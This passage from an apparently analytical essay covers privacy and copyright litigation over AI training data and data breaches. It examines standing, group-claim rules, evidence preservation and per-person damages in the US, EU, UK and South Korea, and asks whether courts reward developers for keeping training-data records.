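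Defence firms wrote many of the accounts of these rulings, and they have an obvious reason to publicise dismissals. Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026) acknowledges that many privacy class actions survive the first motion to dismiss. Standing can still defeat a suit later, as in the case it describes. On 20 July a federal judge refused to certify classes of people whom Magnite, an advertising platform, had tracked with a cookie. The plaintiffs offered no evidence that Magnite had collected identifying information, and its cookie policy said it did not collect names, addresses, phone numbers or emails. Without knowing what private information Magnite had about each person, the judge would have had to examine each person's injury separately.

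A log showing what a company collected from each person could have supplied the missing proof. The Ninth Circuit has allowed classes that include some uninjured people when evidence common to the whole class can identify who was uninjured. Detailed records therefore make it more likely that a court will certify the class and that plaintiffs can prove their data was used, so a company can be better off with a short policy than with a detailed log.

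But these rulings also give companies a reason to change the data itself. A company that removes names before it stores or sells information is less likely to cause a concrete injury, and its customers are safer if someone steals the files. However, a developer that has cut every link between a recording and its speaker may be unable to find the recording when she asks for its deletion.

Plaintiffs who lose on standing in federal court can sometimes continue in state court, because state courts set their own standing rules. BIPA, the Illinois biometric law, requires no proof of loss. If a company moves a state class action to federal court and then wins on standing, the case often returns to state court. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the company used their data.

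### Whose face is in the dataset?

In *Brantley v. Prisma Labs, Inc.*, decided by the Northern District of Illinois in August 2024, Tyrone Brantley mainly had to show that his face had been scanned without his consent, because federal judges in Illinois already treat such a scan as a concrete injury. Prisma makes Lensa, an app that turns selfies into artistic avatars using Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. Stability had trained Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, a German non-profit's public list of web addresses for more than five billion captioned images.

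Brantley had never used Lensa, but he argued that LAION-5B almost certainly contained his face and that Prisma had used it. He had kept a Facebook profile for about 15 years, with nearly 5,000 followers, and had posted photographs on Instagram, Snapchat and two dating apps. Judge Jorge Alonso was not persuaded, because LAION had taken only about a tenth of the images in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and Brantley had not alleged that anyone posted his photographs during the months it covered. Alonso compared him with a South Carolina taxpayer in an earlier case, who could not simply assume that her Social Security number was among the 3.6 million that hackers had exposed from the state's tax database.

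Plaintiffs may usually plead a fact "on information and belief" if only the defendant can know it. Judge Alonso did not let Brantley do this, and refused to order discovery on the point, because LAION-5B was public and two free websites let people search it for their images. Prisma had searched for Brantley's name and found nothing, although that is weak evidence, since many captions do not name the people in a picture.

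In this case, Stability's openness about its training data helped the defendant, Prisma. If Stability had trained on a secret collection, Brantley would have had a stronger argument for pleading on belief, though he would still have needed a specific reason to suspect that it included his photographs. The ruling is also a limited guide to training cases because Prisma had not trained the model and Alonso held that Illinois was the wrong place to sue the company.

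Lensa users had no such trouble proving use, because they had uploaded their own selfies. According to Knowing Machines' *Flora v. Prisma Labs*, the plaintiffs allege that Prisma extracted facial geometry from these pictures and trained on it without the notice and release that Illinois law requires. A California federal court sent that earlier case to arbitration in 2023, according to Dechert, the firm that defended Prisma. Together, the two suits leave fairly little room for group cases, because users who can show that a company has their data have often signed away the right to sue as a group, and people who never signed such terms may not be able to show that it has theirs.

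Facebook and Instagram users in a proposed class action over facial data fall between these positions. Meta hosts their photographs, but it has asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that they cannot show it used their specific photographs to train AI. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta also claims an exemption from the biometric law because it has a financial services subsidiary. *Brantley* helps Meta less than it might seem to, because users have no public index in which to look up whether Meta trained on a photograph, and only Meta can know. If Meta wins on this point anyway, keeping its training data secret will have protected it better than publication protected LAION.

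Plaintiffs may also have to connect their data to a particular model. In September 2025 Judge Eumi Lee dismissed copyright claims over ten Google models because the plaintiffs had not linked their works to those models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Other infringement claims went ahead. A provenance record listing which models used a dataset would show whether such a link existed, and the developer would usually hold that record.

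Occasionally a company itself tells people that their data may have been used. Biometric Update's *US courts training plaintiffs and defendants on repurposing biometric data* reports that Photobucket, an image-hosting site, told at least one Illinois user that his biometric data might already have been sold. More than 100 million users could be eligible for damages in a suit against the site and the then-unnamed buyers. Such a notice is also evidence for the people who receive it, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against sending one.

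### Hospital records that Google certainly had

Unlike Brantley, Matt Dinerstein could prove that his records were in the data, but he also lost. He had been an inpatient at the University of Chicago's hospital in June 2015. According to the 2020 district court opinion in *Dinerstein v. Google and University of Chicago*, the university gave Google the "de-identified" records of every adult patient it had treated from January 2010 to June 2016. The two were building models to predict readmissions and other medical events. Because the data covered every adult patient, Dinerstein did not need a log to show that it included his records.

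In July 2023 the Seventh Circuit held that he lacked standing. Bloomberg Law's *Google's AI Health Predictions Project Beats Privacy Challenge* (2023) attributes the outcome to the removal of identifying details. The issue-by-issue account in Midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC* shows how he tried other routes:

- He argued that Google could identify him by combining the dates in the records with location data from its apps. The judges found this too speculative, as Google had agreed in a contract not to identify anyone and had not tried.
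- He said that the university had broken its promise of confidentiality. A broken promise with no further harm was not enough.
- He claimed that he had overpaid for his care, or deserved a share of what the university gained. The judges found no actual loss, and held that a defendant's gain alone does not injure a plaintiff.

The last point is relevant to the children's suit against OpenAI, which seeks a share of the company's value, arguing that it profited from their data. The suit is in California, where the Ninth Circuit was more favorable to unjust enrichment claims in a 2020 case over Facebook's tracking. The judge in the hotel case read that decision as depending on the "sensitive" and "personal" nature of the information. A 12-year-old's selfies and questions about her weight seem to fit that description far better than hotel bookings do.

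The agreement between Google and the university reduced legal exposure, but it also restricted what Google could do with the records. It protected patients only if Google complied, which patients have no way to check. The judges needed to decide only whether the risk was imminent, so they had no reason to ask for an audit.

### An English claim for 50,000 photographers

English courts do not use the American injury test, but they must be able to tell who a representative claim covers. In such a claim, one person sues for everyone with the "same interest", and the result binds them all. In the High Court's *Getty Images and others -v- Stability AI* (2025), the picture library Thomas M. Barwick, Inc. tried to represent more than 50,000 copyright owners who had licensed work to the image agency Getty. Stability admitted using "at least some" images from Getty's websites to train Stable Diffusion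 but, as Charles Russell Speechlys notes, did not say which ones.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused the claim on 14 January. Part of the group's definition covered owners whose copyright Stability "has infringed". She found this circular because nobody could know who belonged to the group until the trial was over. If Stability won, the group would have no members and the judgment would bind no one. The other part covered owners whose works Stability had used for training. According to McCormick and Patel's *RepresentAItive Actions* (2025), this part also failed because each owner would have had to show that Stability downloaded a particular work in the UK. Freshfields' *Getty v Stability AI* reports that the judge called identifying these people "wholly disproportionate and practically impossible without significant resources".

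Stability's admission included no titles, so it did the company little harm at this stage. Matching an index of the training images against Getty's catalogue might have answered the question that the judge thought impractical to resolve, though it would not have settled where the copying took place. The refusal also reflected poor preparation. The judge criticised both sides for offering no clear plan for a trial, and she accepted that a definition based on specific licence agreements would have been permissible had the claimants raised it in time.

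Freshfields reports that in February the court let Getty pursue the claims without adding the photographers as parties, after Getty promised to cover Stability's losses if any of them sued separately. Getty's own contracts identified the group, so Stability's records weren't needed for that purpose. People who merely appear in photographs have no such contracts, so a similar claim over faces would still run into the problem of identifying who belongs to the group.

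The court never ruled on Getty's training claim. Milbank's *Getty v Stability AI* records that Stability had disputed that the training took place in the UK, and SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025) reports that Getty abandoned the claim during the proceedings. Getty nevertheless told Press Gazette that the November judgment confirmed Stability had trained on its works, and that it would use the finding in its American case.

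### When secrecy ends a suit and when records do

In January 2025 a paying LinkedIn subscriber sued the company, alleging that it had disclosed customers' private messages to others for training AI models. He relied largely on a change to LinkedIn's privacy policy and a new data-sharing setting. He withdrew the suit nine days later, and his lawyer said that LinkedIn had shown them evidence that it had not used private messages for this purpose. LinkedIn avoided a motion to dismiss and possibly years of litigation. The evidence convinced a lawyer whose fee depended on winning, but no judge weighed it and the public never saw it, so the case doesn't establish how good LinkedIn's records were.

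LinkedIn only needed to prove that one category of data never entered training. A company can do this by documenting the sources of each dataset, without logging every file. Proving that a crawl missed a particular person is much harder, because her voice could be on someone else's podcast under a title that doesn't mention her.

A log of training data protects a developer only against people whose data it never copied, so the log's value depends on who sues. A developer that licenses a small, known collection will mostly face claims from people whose data is not in it. A developer that has copied much of the public web will mostly face claims from people whose data it did copy, so it gains much more from keeping the contents secret.

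Keeping training data secret protects a developer best against plaintiffs who have no relationship with the company and can show only a probability that their data is in the training set. This protection is less reliable when the company is known to hold the plaintiffs' data, or when the judge accepts that only the company could know what happened to it. Secrecy also works mainly until discovery begins.

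### Discovery and lost evidence

Full discovery usually begins once a claim survives the first motions, within limits that the judge sets according to relevance and cost. The plaintiff's experts may then examine the dataset, so the developer can no longer object that the plaintiff doesn't know what is in it. In the copyright suits that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI in New York, OpenAI let the publishers' lawyers search its training data on machines that it controlled. In November 2024 its engineers accidentally erased some of the results. The publishers said that they had to redo about a week of work, but did not accuse OpenAI of doing so deliberately. An indexed record of sources would have shortened such searches for both sides.

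A company that expects a lawsuit has a duty to preserve relevant evidence. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what happens in federal court when electronic information disappears:

1. The judge asks whether the company should have kept the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it.
2. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no stronger than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the plaintiffs present evidence about the loss.
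3. Only if the company intended to deprive the other side of the information may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against the company.

This rule is narrower than the presumption that Porat and Stein proposed. Careless deletion is not enough for the strongest penalties, and the rule does not apply to information that never existed. A developer that erased its crawl logs after the first complaint would take a serious risk, but one that had never kept any would break no duty under the rule. With so many suits under way, a large developer would struggle to claim that it did not expect litigation over training data. The rule therefore gives such a developer a strong reason to keep its existing logs and some reason not to start new ones.

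### Keeping evidence that users want deleted

Preserving evidence can also conflict with privacy. In the New York cases, the publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence that the chatbot reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this would break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or business customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing.

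OpenAI's general obligation to preserve new logs ended in September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement, but the company had to keep the logs it had already saved. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Most of the people in the sample had no part in the dispute.

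For several months, a lawsuit over other people's rights led OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. The order covered conversations, not training sets, so it added nothing to the record of where OpenAI's training data came from. A similar order over a training set could cause more difficulty. If some speakers sued the podcast developer while others asked it to delete their episodes, the developer might have to keep all the files until the case ended, perhaps for years.

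A judge can reduce the conflict by having the developer move the disputed files to storage that only its lawyers can open and stop training on them. The developer could instead delete the episodes but keep their hashes and removal dates. These would show that a known file was in the training set and when it was removed, but nobody could recover the voices from them. A speaker who no longer has her own copy could not use the hashes to prove anything, so a judge might still insist on keeping the recordings.

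## Court rulings on what a misuse of data is worth

Once claimants have proved that a company misused their data, a judge decides how much it owes them. This sum is d in the model above. A higher d does little to make record-keeping the cheaper choice, but it largely determines whether anyone sues. Suppose a case costs a lawyer $4 million to run, has a 40% chance of success, and earns her 30% of whatever the group wins. To break even on average, she needs a potential award of about $33 million. That is $33 each for a group of a million people, but about $1,670 each if only 2% of them join.

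This arithmetic holds only if the judge can award everyone the same amount, or at least sort people into a few categories. If each member has to describe her distress and answer the company's questions about it, hearing a $100 claim will probably cost more than $100, and suing as a group saves much less. Courts in Europe, the United States and South Korea differ on how much to award, and even more on whether they can set one amount for a whole group.

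### What counts as damage in the EU

Article 82 of the GDPR doesn't define non-material damage. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, first interpreted the article in *Österreichische Post* in May 2023. Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to favour. One man was offended to learn which party it had linked him to. He asked for €1,000 for his anger and loss of confidence, although the company had not passed the estimate on to anyone. The Court laid down these rules:

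- The claimant must prove a breach of the GDPR, some damage, and a causal link between them. A breach alone is not damage.
- National courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.
- National law decides how to calculate the sum, which must make up for the harm in full but need not punish the company.

The Court later ruled on how little harm is enough for compensation. In December 2023, after hackers stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, it held that fear of future misuse can be damage if the national judge finds the fear well founded. A month later it ruled on a case in which staff at a German electronics shop had handed a customer's paperwork to another shopper and got it back within half an hour. It held that if nobody had read the papers, the risk of misuse was purely hypothetical and the customer could not claim for it. In October 2024,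 in a case about personal details that Bulgaria's company register had put online, the Court held that even a temporary loss of control over personal data can be damage, however slight, if the person shows that she suffered it.

None of these cases involved training a model. A voice recording that only a training program has processed resembles the unread paperwork. But a speaker can't retrieve a recording that a crawler has copied, so in that respect she is closer to the person in the company register.

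### A hundred euros in Germany

Germany's Federal Court of Justice put a figure on loss of control over personal data in November 2024. In 2018 and 2019, unknown people had entered large numbers of possible phone numbers into Facebook's contact search and collected names and other details from the matching accounts. Data on about 533 million users appeared online in 2021. One German user sued and was awarded €250 at trial, but an appeal court dismissed his claim because he had not shown enough distress.

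The Federal Court disagreed with the appeal court and held that losing control of the data is itself damage, even if nobody misuses the data and the person feels no particular fear. It sent the case back and suggested that around €100 would be acceptable. To set the amount, judges should consider how sensitive the data is, who could see it, how long the loss lasted and whether the person could regain control, for example by changing a phone number. Most of these facts were nearly the same for everyone in the leak. About six million of the users were German, so at €100 each they could have claimed about €600 million, but each would have had to sue or join a case.

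Other German courts have awarded more for online tracking, where a platform collects data about a user's visits to other companies' websites. Munich's appeal court considered €750 appropriate for the loss of control (OLG München, *Ansprüche aufgrund der Nutzung von Drittanbieter-Tools durch Plattformbetreiber*, 2025). A different panel of the court awarded €1,500 and allowed a further appeal (OLG München, *Mitverantwortlichkeit von Betreibern sozialer Netzwerke für mittels Business Tools erhobene personenbezogene Daten*, 2026). PPC Land's *Dresden court hits Meta with €1,500 GDPR fine over Instagram tracking* (2026) reports the same sum for an Instagram user in April, though the payment was compensation to the user, not a fine. Another claimant received only €250 in a similar case.

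These were individual suits, so the spread could reflect differences between the users or between the judges. Tracking also reveals much more about a person than a phone number does, so awards of €100 and €1,500 may be consistent. Awards for training on private messages would probably be closer to those in the tracking cases, and awards for training on a public podcast would be closer to those for phone numbers, or lower.

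### Can a court fix one sum for everyone?

The Dutch association SOMI has asked courts in two countries to award non-material damages to a large group, with opposite results so far. In the Netherlands, it is one of three organisations suing TikTok over its use of personal data. The Amsterdam District Court let their claims for financial loss go ahead but refused to hear the claims for non-material damage together, because users' experiences of the app and emotional reactions differed too much.

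The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that refusal on 7 October 2025. According to Houthoff's *Collective action against TikTok* (2025), the judges reasoned that every user's claim depends on the same alleged violations and facts, and that a court can handle large differences between users by dividing them into categories. Clifford Chance's *Lessons from 2025* adds that the judges considered age among these differences, and that they did not consider it a bar that some users may have suffered no damage.

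The same court removed a cut-off date that had excluded anyone who joined TikTok after 9 November 2022. People who open accounts while the case is running can now fall within the group, so TikTok's exposure could grow with its user base. The court awarded no damages. It decided only that the claims are suitable for a group case, and it postponed deciding whether it has jurisdiction over the GDPR claims until the Court of Justice answers questions from a similar suit against Amazon. According to CMS's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal confirms the Netherlands as a key jurisdiction* (2025), no Dutch collective privacy case against a technology company had yet reached a decision on the merits.

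In Germany, SOMI sued X, formerly Twitter, over tracking for personalised content and advertising, and over a software bug that allegedly let outsiders match accounts with phone numbers or email addresses. It sought at least €750 for each user in Germany. The Berlin Court of Appeal (Kammergericht) dismissed the case on 30 April 2026 because the extent of the harm has to be assessed person by person, according to MLex's *X sees lawsuit over GDPR breach allegations dismissed in Germany* (2026).

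German law allows a collective claim for money only if the members' claims are essentially of the same kind. Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026) explains why the Berlin judges applied this condition strictly. A German case of this type has two stages. First, the court decides the common questions and specifies how consumers can prove that they qualify. Then an administrator checks those proofs and distributes the money, without assessing anyone's individual harm. The court therefore has no later opportunity to adjust a sum that is too high for one user and too low for another. The judges listed the circumstances that could change the sum:

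- how long the user lost control of the data
- whether she developed fear, distress or other negative emotions
- whether anyone actually misused the data
- what kind of data it was and how sensitive
- whether she had already lost control of the same data in some other way
- how she handled her own data, including what she chose to make public
- how long and how intensively she used the platform
- for minors, their age and maturity

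SOMI proposed using an average user as the standard, but the court found no such standard in German law. It also refused to set a minimum amount for everyone that users could increase through individual suits, because this would defeat the purpose of combining the claims. When Gibson Dunn wrote about the case in July, the judgment could still be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which had not ruled on a similar case. Gibson Dunn, which defends companies, expects other claimants to narrow their claims or sue in more permissive countries.

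The Berlin and Amsterdam rulings differ partly because Dutch judges can set up categories later, while German judges have to settle the criteria before the administrator starts work. But the Berlin ruling is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the Federal Court's €100 figure. If losing control of a phone number is damage even without distress, a judge could arguably award a modest sum to everyone who lost control of the same data in the same incident. SOMI asked for €750 over two different kinds of conduct, and an association that asked for €100 over the bug alone might have had a better chance.

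A platform records several of the Berlin court's factors. X has data on how long someone has had an account, how often she uses it, what she posts publicly and perhaps her age. An association that obtained this data could use it to propose categories, although the data would not show fear or distress. As in the Magnite case, a developer that had kept only unlabelled recordings could argue more convincingly that every speaker needs a separate hearing.

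### England: from four million iPhones to 432 envelopes

English judges had already reached the same conclusion as the Berlin court, under an older law. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, alleging that Google had secretly tracked them through the Safari browser in 2011 and 2012. He suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. To avoid individual hearings, he argued that everyone had at least lost control over their data and could claim the same sum for it.

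The UK Supreme Court rejected this unanimously. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, then in force, a claimant had to prove financial loss or distress caused by the breach, which requires evidence about each person. Lloyd also argued that each user could claim the fee Google would have paid for permission. The Court replied that this fee would be nil if it counted only what was true of every member of the group, because some members might have had their data collected very briefly and for no benefit to Google.

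*Prismall v Google* (2024) concerned more sensitive data. A London hospital trust had given the records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, Google's AI company, which was developing an app to detect kidney injury. Andrew Prismall sued on behalf of all the patients for misuse of private information, a separate wrong for which English courts do award damages for loss of control. The Court of Appeal still dismissed the case. Some patients' records might contain only a trivial fact, such as a hospital visit, and some patients had talked publicly about their illnesses. A court has to judge a claim made for a whole group by its weakest member, who in this case had no realistic claim.

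Prismall might have had a better claim if he had defined a smaller group, such as patients with certain diagnoses, but to do that he would have needed to know whose records DeepMind held and what was in them. In Chicago, Matt Dinerstein knew that his records were in the data but could not show that he had lost anything.

In *Farley v Paymaster* (Court of Appeal, 2025), 432 current and former police officers sued together as named individuals after a pension administrator posted their annual statements to out-of-date addresses. The statements contained salaries, dates of birth and national insurance numbers, and the officers feared that criminals might have read them. In the High Court, only 14 claimants could show an arguable case that someone had opened the envelope. The judge allowed those claims to continue and struck out the rest, calling them a "near miss".

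On appeal, Lord Justice Warby held that posting a statement to the wrong address can breach the GDPR whether or not anyone reads it, and that the damage need not reach a threshold of seriousness. But he held that a fear of misuse counts as damage only if it is well founded, and that a court must decide this for each officer individually. Each officer had already filed a schedule describing their reaction. Some called it "mild" or "temporary", and about 34 said they had felt no distress.

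The officers were asking for £1,250 each, or £540,000 in total, excluding the claims for psychiatric injury. Their case, *Michael Farley and 431 others v Paymaster (1836) Limited*, has been running since 2021 and has now reached the UK Supreme Court, which has listed a hearing for 7 and 8 October 2026 on whether a threshold of seriousness applies. Restoring a threshold would probably end many claims over training data in England, since most people are likely to be more annoyed than frightened to learn that a model has processed their voice.

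### Paying for the use instead of the distress

Claimants can avoid arguing about emotional harm by asking for the value of the data. The organisations suing TikTok do this in their claim for financial loss, which Clifford Chance describes as a claim for TikTok's profits or the economic value of the data. The children suing OpenAI go further and ask for a share of the company.

In Britain, Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a competition lawyer, is suing Meta on behalf of millions of Facebook users in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which can hear opt-out cases. She alleges that Meta abused its dominant position by making them hand over data as a condition of using Facebook. Meta could argue at trial that users lost nothing because it would never have paid them for their data. Gormsen therefore added a claim for "user damages", which compensate people for the value of controlling their data, whether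 or not Meta would have paid for it.

The tribunal allowed the addition in September 2025, calling the law far from straightforward. Meta then lost an appeal against the decision, as Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim* reports. The tribunal plans to hold the trial in 2027. If Gormsen wins on this point, the sum could be roughly the same for everyone, because it would depend on Meta's terms and not on anyone's state of mind. The approach may not work against most AI developers, because claimants must show that the company dominates a market.

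Each person's fee for the use of their data in training might well be tiny. If a developer would have paid $1 million to license a million recordings, each speaker's share would be $1. Developers' records would matter a great deal because a log of licensing deals shows what the company was willing to pay for comparable data.

### Fixed sums in Illinois

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a company owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual loss if that is higher. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person can claim these statutory damages without proving any harm beyond the violation itself, so every member of a class can ask for the same sum.

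In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court held that a company violates the law again with each scan. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had required employees to scan their fingers to use its computers, and estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 people. An employee who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 days could have claimed $500,000 for negligence alone. The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data by the same method, which would reduce that employee's claim to $1,000. A separate limit covers repeated disclosures to the same recipient, so a developer that collected a voiceprint and passed it on might still owe two sums. Federal trial judges disagreed about whether the limit on collection applies to scans made before the change.

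In practice, the damages figures in BIPA are maximums. The court in *Cothron* described damages under BIPA as discretionary and said a judge could choose a sum that deters violations without destroying the business. In a case about truck drivers' fingerprints, a jury found that the railway company BNSF had recklessly violated BIPA 45,600 times, and the judge entered a judgment of $228 million. After *Cothron*, he threw out that sum and ordered a new trial on damages, but the two sides settled before it took place.

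### South Korea's award for training a chatbot

Most of the rulings above concern leaks, tracking or fingerprints, but a South Korean court has awarded money for training an AI system on private messages. Scatter Lab, a Seoul company, ran an app that analysed people's romantic relationships from chats they uploaded. The company then used the chats to develop Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman.

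According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the case concerned some 9.4 billion lines of conversation from about 600,000 users. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear, meaningful consent. The court rejected the company's arguments that the users' identities were sufficiently disguised and that training counted as scientific research, for which Korean law does not require consent. Lee (2025) reports in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that the court awarded 100,000 won ($73) to 400,000 won per person and that the company has appealed.

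Only the plaintiffs received these awards. If all 600,000 users had won the same sums, Scatter Lab would have owed between 60 and 240 billion won (roughly $44 million to $175 million), which would threaten the survival of many start-ups. The other people in the users' conversations had not uploaded anything and had no agreement with the app.

The lower figure matches what a South Korean mediation committee proposed in July 2026 over a data leak at the online retailer Coupang. *Coupang ordered to pay data leak victims $70 each* (Jung, 2026) reports that the company was to pay 100,000 won to each of 50 applicants, or 5 million won in total. The regulator's fine was 625 billion won, about 125,000 times as much. Paying all 33.7 million affected customers at the same rate would have cost 3.37 trillion won (about $2.4 billion), which is more than the fine.

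### The same million users under each rule

Suppose a million adults have each sent 100 messages on a voice-chat app, and the company trains a speech model on those messages without valid consent. Nobody disputes whose data the company used, because the accounts show it, and a court has already ruled that the company broke the law. The table shows what the company might owe, assuming that 2% of users join the lawsuit where they must sign up and 0.6% leave where they are included automatically. The Illinois figures also assume that all the users live there and that the company extracted voiceprints.

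| Rule | Sum per person | If all million were paid | What a group case could yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Federal Court's suggestion | €100 | €100m | Nothing under the Berlin ruling; €2m if a higher court reverses it |
| Germany, lower Munich tracking award | €750 | €750m | Nothing under the Berlin ruling; €15m if a higher court reverses it |
| Netherlands, with the German €100 | €100 | €100m | €99.4m |
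| England, one person suing for everyone | None without individual proof | None | Nothing |
| England, named claimants | £1,250 (the sum sought in *Farley*) | £1.25bn | £25m, less every claim where the fear is not well founded |
| South Korea, Scatter Lab awards | 100,000 to 400,000 won | 100bn to 400bn won | 2bn to 8bn won ($1.5m to $5.8m) |
| Illinois, negligent | $1,000 | $1bn | $994m |
| Illinois, reckless | $5,000 | $5bn | $4.97bn |

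The sums per person for Illinois and Germany differ by a factor of about ten, and the group totals by a factor of nearly 500. Most of the gap in totals comes from who is in the group. A Dutch court that awarded the German sum of €100 per person would reach a total fifty times the German one. The Dutch row is the least certain because its figure depends on two assumptions, that the Court of Justice permits such cases and that Dutch judges would choose a sum this high for everyone. The total might be quite different if judges set different sums for different categories of user. For example, it would be €110 million if 200,000 users who had shared intimate messages received €300 each, another 500,000 received €100 each and the rest received nothing.

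Damages in Illinois look less extreme for a developer whose users live all over the country. The state has under 4% of the US population, so a national group of a million would include about 37,000 residents, whose negligence claims would be worth $37 million. But before the 2024 change, if every message counted as a violation, a million Illinois residents could in theory have claimed $100 billion. No court would have awarded that, but a company negotiating a settlement couldn't ignore it.

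### Does any rule reward good records?

Good records reduce the number of people a developer owes money to. Depending on the law, they might also reduce the amount owed to each person who didn't consent.

In the EU, good records generally don't reduce the damages a company owes. The Court of Justice has held that Article 82 of the GDPR exists to compensate, so a judge may not adjust the sum according to how badly the company was at fault. In October 2024, in a case from Latvia, the court added that a company's attitude and motives cannot justify paying someone less than their actual damage. An apology may be enough, but only if it fully makes up for the harm. A developer that kept an excellent log and one that kept nothing would therefore owe the same sum, for example €100, to a speaker who never agreed to the use of their data.

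EU law makes records useful in deciding whether a developer owes anything. A company that relies on consent must prove that consent was given, and after a leak it must also prove that its security was adequate. An access log could help to show that nobody had opened a recording, and so that any fear of misuse was not well founded. In *Farley*, 102 statements came back unopened, which makes it hard for the officers they concerned to argue that someone read them. People in the EU can also demand information about how a company processes their data, a right that the Munich court upheld in its €750 judgment. A user can therefore ask about training before she sues, although an unhelpful answer may leave her no better off than Tyrone Brantley was in Illinois.

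South Korean law comes closer to rewarding companies that take care of data. After a leak, a person can claim up to 3 million won without proving any loss. But the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) held on 4 December that a company owes nothing if it proves that the person suffered no distress worth compensating. The court said judges should consider, among other things, how the company managed the data and what it did to limit the damage. The case concerned a hack of a website with 403,298 members. The plaintiff's exposed data was only an encrypted password and an email address with no name attached. More than two years later there was no sign of extra spam, and the company had promptly reported the hack and told users to change their passwords. The plaintiff received nothing, although the regulator had penalised the company for inadequate security.

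The Korean test is all or nothing, and it covers data that someone has lost, stolen, leaked or altered. A developer that deliberately trains on messages it already holds has arguably done none of these things. The evidence that helped the website was about its encryption and its response to the hack, and a list of where the data came from and who agreed to its use would not have helped.

Only Illinois law sets damages in a way that might plausibly make the amount depend on a developer's records. Suppose a court treats a developer with full records as negligent and one without any as reckless, and the model's other figures stay the same. Having no records then costs 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 billion, or $250 million. With records and 70% consent, the cost is 0.5 × 0.8 × $300 million plus $2 million, or $122 million. Keeping records costs less once consent passes 38%, compared with 92.5% when damages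 were $100 per person.

However, the log could also raise the sum. The developer in the podcast example recorded which feeds forbade copying and how few releases it had obtained, and then trained two models on the recordings anyway. A claimant's lawyer would call that reckless and cite the developer's own spreadsheet as evidence, while a company that never checked could say that it had merely been careless. If the court accepted both arguments, a developer with records and 70% consent would expect to pay $602 million, and one without records $50 million. BIPA does not define recklessness, so a developer deciding whether to start a log would have to guess which of these calculations a judge would accept.

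## Studies of data breach lawsuits

Most lawsuits over training data are too recent for researchers to have measured their effects. Lawsuits over data breaches, in which outsiders obtain personal data that a company stored, go back much further. American states require companies to tell people about many breaches, so researchers can list the breaches, see which ones led to lawsuits and study what the companies did afterwards. In both types of case, each person in a very large group has usually lost little, and the first dispute is often about whether the plaintiffs have standing to sue.

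A company does not choose to be breached, and it has its own reasons to prevent another breach, such as ransom demands and lost days of business. Any improvement afterwards may therefore be due mostly to the attack rather than the lawsuit. A developer that trains on recordings without consent does so deliberately and profits from it. It has less reason of its own to stop, so a lawsuit could in principle change its behaviour more than it would change that of a breached bank.

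### Which breaches end up in court

For *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), Sasha Romanosky, David Hoffman and Alessandro Acquisti collected more than 230 US federal breach suits from 2000 to 2010 and compared breaches that led to a suit with breaches that did not. The odds of a suit were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring, which warns people if someone opens an account in their name. Companies settled 30% more often when the plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or when the court had certified a class.

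Odds differ slightly from probabilities. If 4 in 100 breaches ordinarily lead to a suit, the odds are 4 to 96. Multiplying those odds by 3.5 would mean about 13 suits per 100 breaches, and dividing them by six would mean fewer than one.

Some of these correlations may have other explanations. A company that offers credit monitoring may also have written a clearer notice or lost less sensitive data. Courts often certify a class only so that they can approve a settlement the two sides have already reached, so certification could partly result from settling. The suits predate the 2021 *TransUnion* ruling, which made it harder to sue without evidence of harm.

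Still, a company that read these figures would probably offer credit monitoring soon after a breach. This helps the people affected but weakens their case, because they can no longer claim that they had to buy the service themselves. It does not protect the data the company still holds from another breach. The closest equivalent for an AI developer might be a form that lets people opt out of future training. It would cost little and answer part of the complaint, but it would not change models already trained on the data.

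### Several suits for one breach

The suits in that study averaged about 21 a year. One reported total for 2023 is 2,040, nearly a hundred times as many, although the two counts may not cover the same courts or types of case.

Part of the growth comes from lawyers filing separate complaints about the same incident. Mayer Brown's *2024 Cyber Litigation Legal Update* (2024) lists 279 federal complaints over attacks involving Progress Software and Fortra, whose file-transfer products many organisations used. It also lists 140 over an incident at a telecommunications provider, 79 over one at a healthcare company and 28 over one at a biotech company. Together, these five incidents produced 526 complaints. Judges usually combine such cases, so a company does not expect to pay separately for each complaint.

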